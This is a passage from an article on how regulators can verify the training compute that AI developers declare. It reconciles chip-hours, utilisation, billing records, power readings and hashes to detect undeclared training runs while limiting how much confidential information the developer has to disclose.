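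| 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | 28.1 million | 2.8 million | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4.06 × 10^25 | 43% | 26.5 million | 4.3 million | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4.06 × 10^25 | 38% | 30.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

Nothing here suggests that Meta hid a training run, because the MFU figures describe only steady training. An average MFU of 34.6% would account for every hour. If slow periods after restarts reduced Llama's MFU by the same proportion as in the run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, its main figure of 41% would fall to about 35%, very close to that average.

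But a verifier can't accept that explanation merely because it fits. The operator of a hidden run could give the same one.

### Which record would explain the missing hours?

Each innocent cause should leave different evidence. We calculate the amounts below by starting from the 6 million unexplained hours and changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Hours it could explain | Record that would settle it |
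|---|---|---|
| Average MFU of 38% instead of 43% | 3.3 million | Protected utilisation readings for the whole run |
| Attention left out of the declared total | 1.7 million | Number of tokens at each sequence length |
| Breakdowns and restarts | about 0.3 million | Failure logs, with the step number before and after each restart |
| Supervised fine-tuning included in the hours | about 0.2 million | Job records and the saved states from that stage |
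| Chips reserved but idle | Depends on the length of the idle periods | Power readings for each server |

The estimate for breakdowns uses the 1% loss that Erben and colleagues cite, which is less than two minutes per GPU failure. To account for all 6 million hours, every failure would have to stop the whole cluster for about 35 minutes. An operator who claimed this should be able to show hundreds of matching entries in its repair log.

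The saved states can also show how quickly training progressed. If the operator sends the verifier a hash of each state as soon as it is saved, the verifier can work out the pace from the arrival times. With 16,384 chips and batches of 16 million tokens, Llama would take about 5.9 seconds per step at 41% MFU, while the reported chip-hours imply an average of about 7 seconds. The arrival times would confirm that training was slower than expected, but they wouldn't show why. Running a hidden job on the same chips for part of each hour would also slow the declared one. Power readings could help distinguish this from chips sitting idle, because waiting chips should draw less power than chips busy with other work.

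For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the cloud provider add up the chip-hours used by all of a customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. If a customer paid for 30 million chip-hours but its jobs were active for only 25 million, the chips may have been idle for the other 5 million. If the customer and the provider are separate companies, the customer has no control over the bills, so this check is stronger than a log the customer wrote.

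The verifier should also check that the operator's explanations don't overlap. Breakdowns lower the average MFU, so an operator that claims both the lower average and the time lost to breakdowns is counting some hours twice, and could hide other work in the extra hours.

### What does the operator have to reveal?

These checks reveal different amounts of confidential information. Chip-hours show how much a company spent on a model but don't reveal how the company trained it, as the declared plan does.

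A competitor that knows a dense model's training compute and parameter count can estimate how many tokens the developer used to train it. For example, if the model has 405 billion parameters and training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, dividing the compute by six times the parameter count gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. A regulator that publishes compute totals could therefore expose the size of a dataset that the developer meant to keep secret.

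The records needed for accounting vary widely:

| Evidence | What the verifier learns | How to limit exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing totals | The customer's scale and the timing of its projects | Report totals per period instead of individual jobs |
| Site electricity | Approximate activity of the whole facility | Keep detailed readings on site |
| Counters for each chip | How efficiently the operator trains | Release averages and check a random sample |
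| Fast current readings | Possibly the structure of the model | Analyse readings on site and release only the result |
| Saved states, data and code | Almost everything about the model | Give the verifier hashes and re-execute in a trusted cluster |

The export-control proposal would have providers report each customer's total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or accredited auditors, supported by billing and utilisation records. The officials would not need the model. For meters, Baker and colleagues cite International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, in which inspectors read device logs on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could also inspect a random sample of the devices to check for unauthorised functions.

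With hashes, an operator can delay disclosure until a check is necessary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing and timestamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later show that its declared work matches those hashes. The method doesn't address undeclared facilities.

Comparing all four estimates may require far more access than calculating a single upper limit. If a small operator's chips could not have reached the threshold, disclosing its training plan to the verifier would expose trade secrets for no benefit.

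### What to do when the estimates conflict

It makes sense to begin with checks that need little sensitive information and can produce large errors. Suppose an operator declares 0.9 × 10^25 model operations for one model. From the cluster's counter readings, the verifier estimates 3.0 × 10^25 operations, because it doesn't know the number format and has assumed FP8 throughout.

| Check | Finding | Chip-based estimate afterwards |
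|---|---|---|
| Units | Both sides count a multiplication and an addition as two operations | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Boundary | 0.6 × 10^25 operations were for serving users in FP8 | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | The training ran in BF16 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Recomputation | The chips recomputed all activations | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Coverage | Readings are missing for 1.2 million chip-hours | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, plus any unrecorded work |
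| Idle time | External meters show idle power during those hours | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The verifier checks units first because a misunderstanding about them can change the total by a factor of two or more. Some developers report compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the number of operations that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 10^20 in its guide, and using the rounded figure would overstate a run's compute by about 16%.

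The verifier and the operator then have to agree which work belongs in the total. If they exclude serving jobs, the verifier can compare the remaining compute with the declaration, but the operator must show that the excluded jobs really served users. Otherwise, the operator could label part of its training as serving.

The execution plan should state the format and recomputation policy, and the verifier can confirm them by re-running a few segments. In the example, the estimates match after these corrections, but the verifier still has to check coverage. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 1.7 × 10^24 BF16 operations in the 1.2 million missing chip-hours. If they spent that time on the same model without recomputation, the model's total would be about 1.07 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold. The verifier can use the external power readings to tell whether the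 chips were idle, because an idle H100 server draws about a quarter as much power as one training a language model.

Every correction in this example lowers the chip-based estimate and helps the operator, so the verifier should rely as far as possible on records that existed before it asked about the gap, such as hashes the operator had already submitted, bills from another company or readings from a protected meter. It should give much less weight to an explanation that the operator can support only with files created afterwards.

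If a substantial gap remains after all this, undeclared work becomes a serious possibility. Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The same applies to unexplained chip-hours. The verifier can re-execute more segments, inspect the chips and interview the people who ran them. Employees may know about work that never appeared in the records, and Erben and colleagues note that EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

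An operator may refuse to provide the missing records. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a lack of cooperation can count as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.
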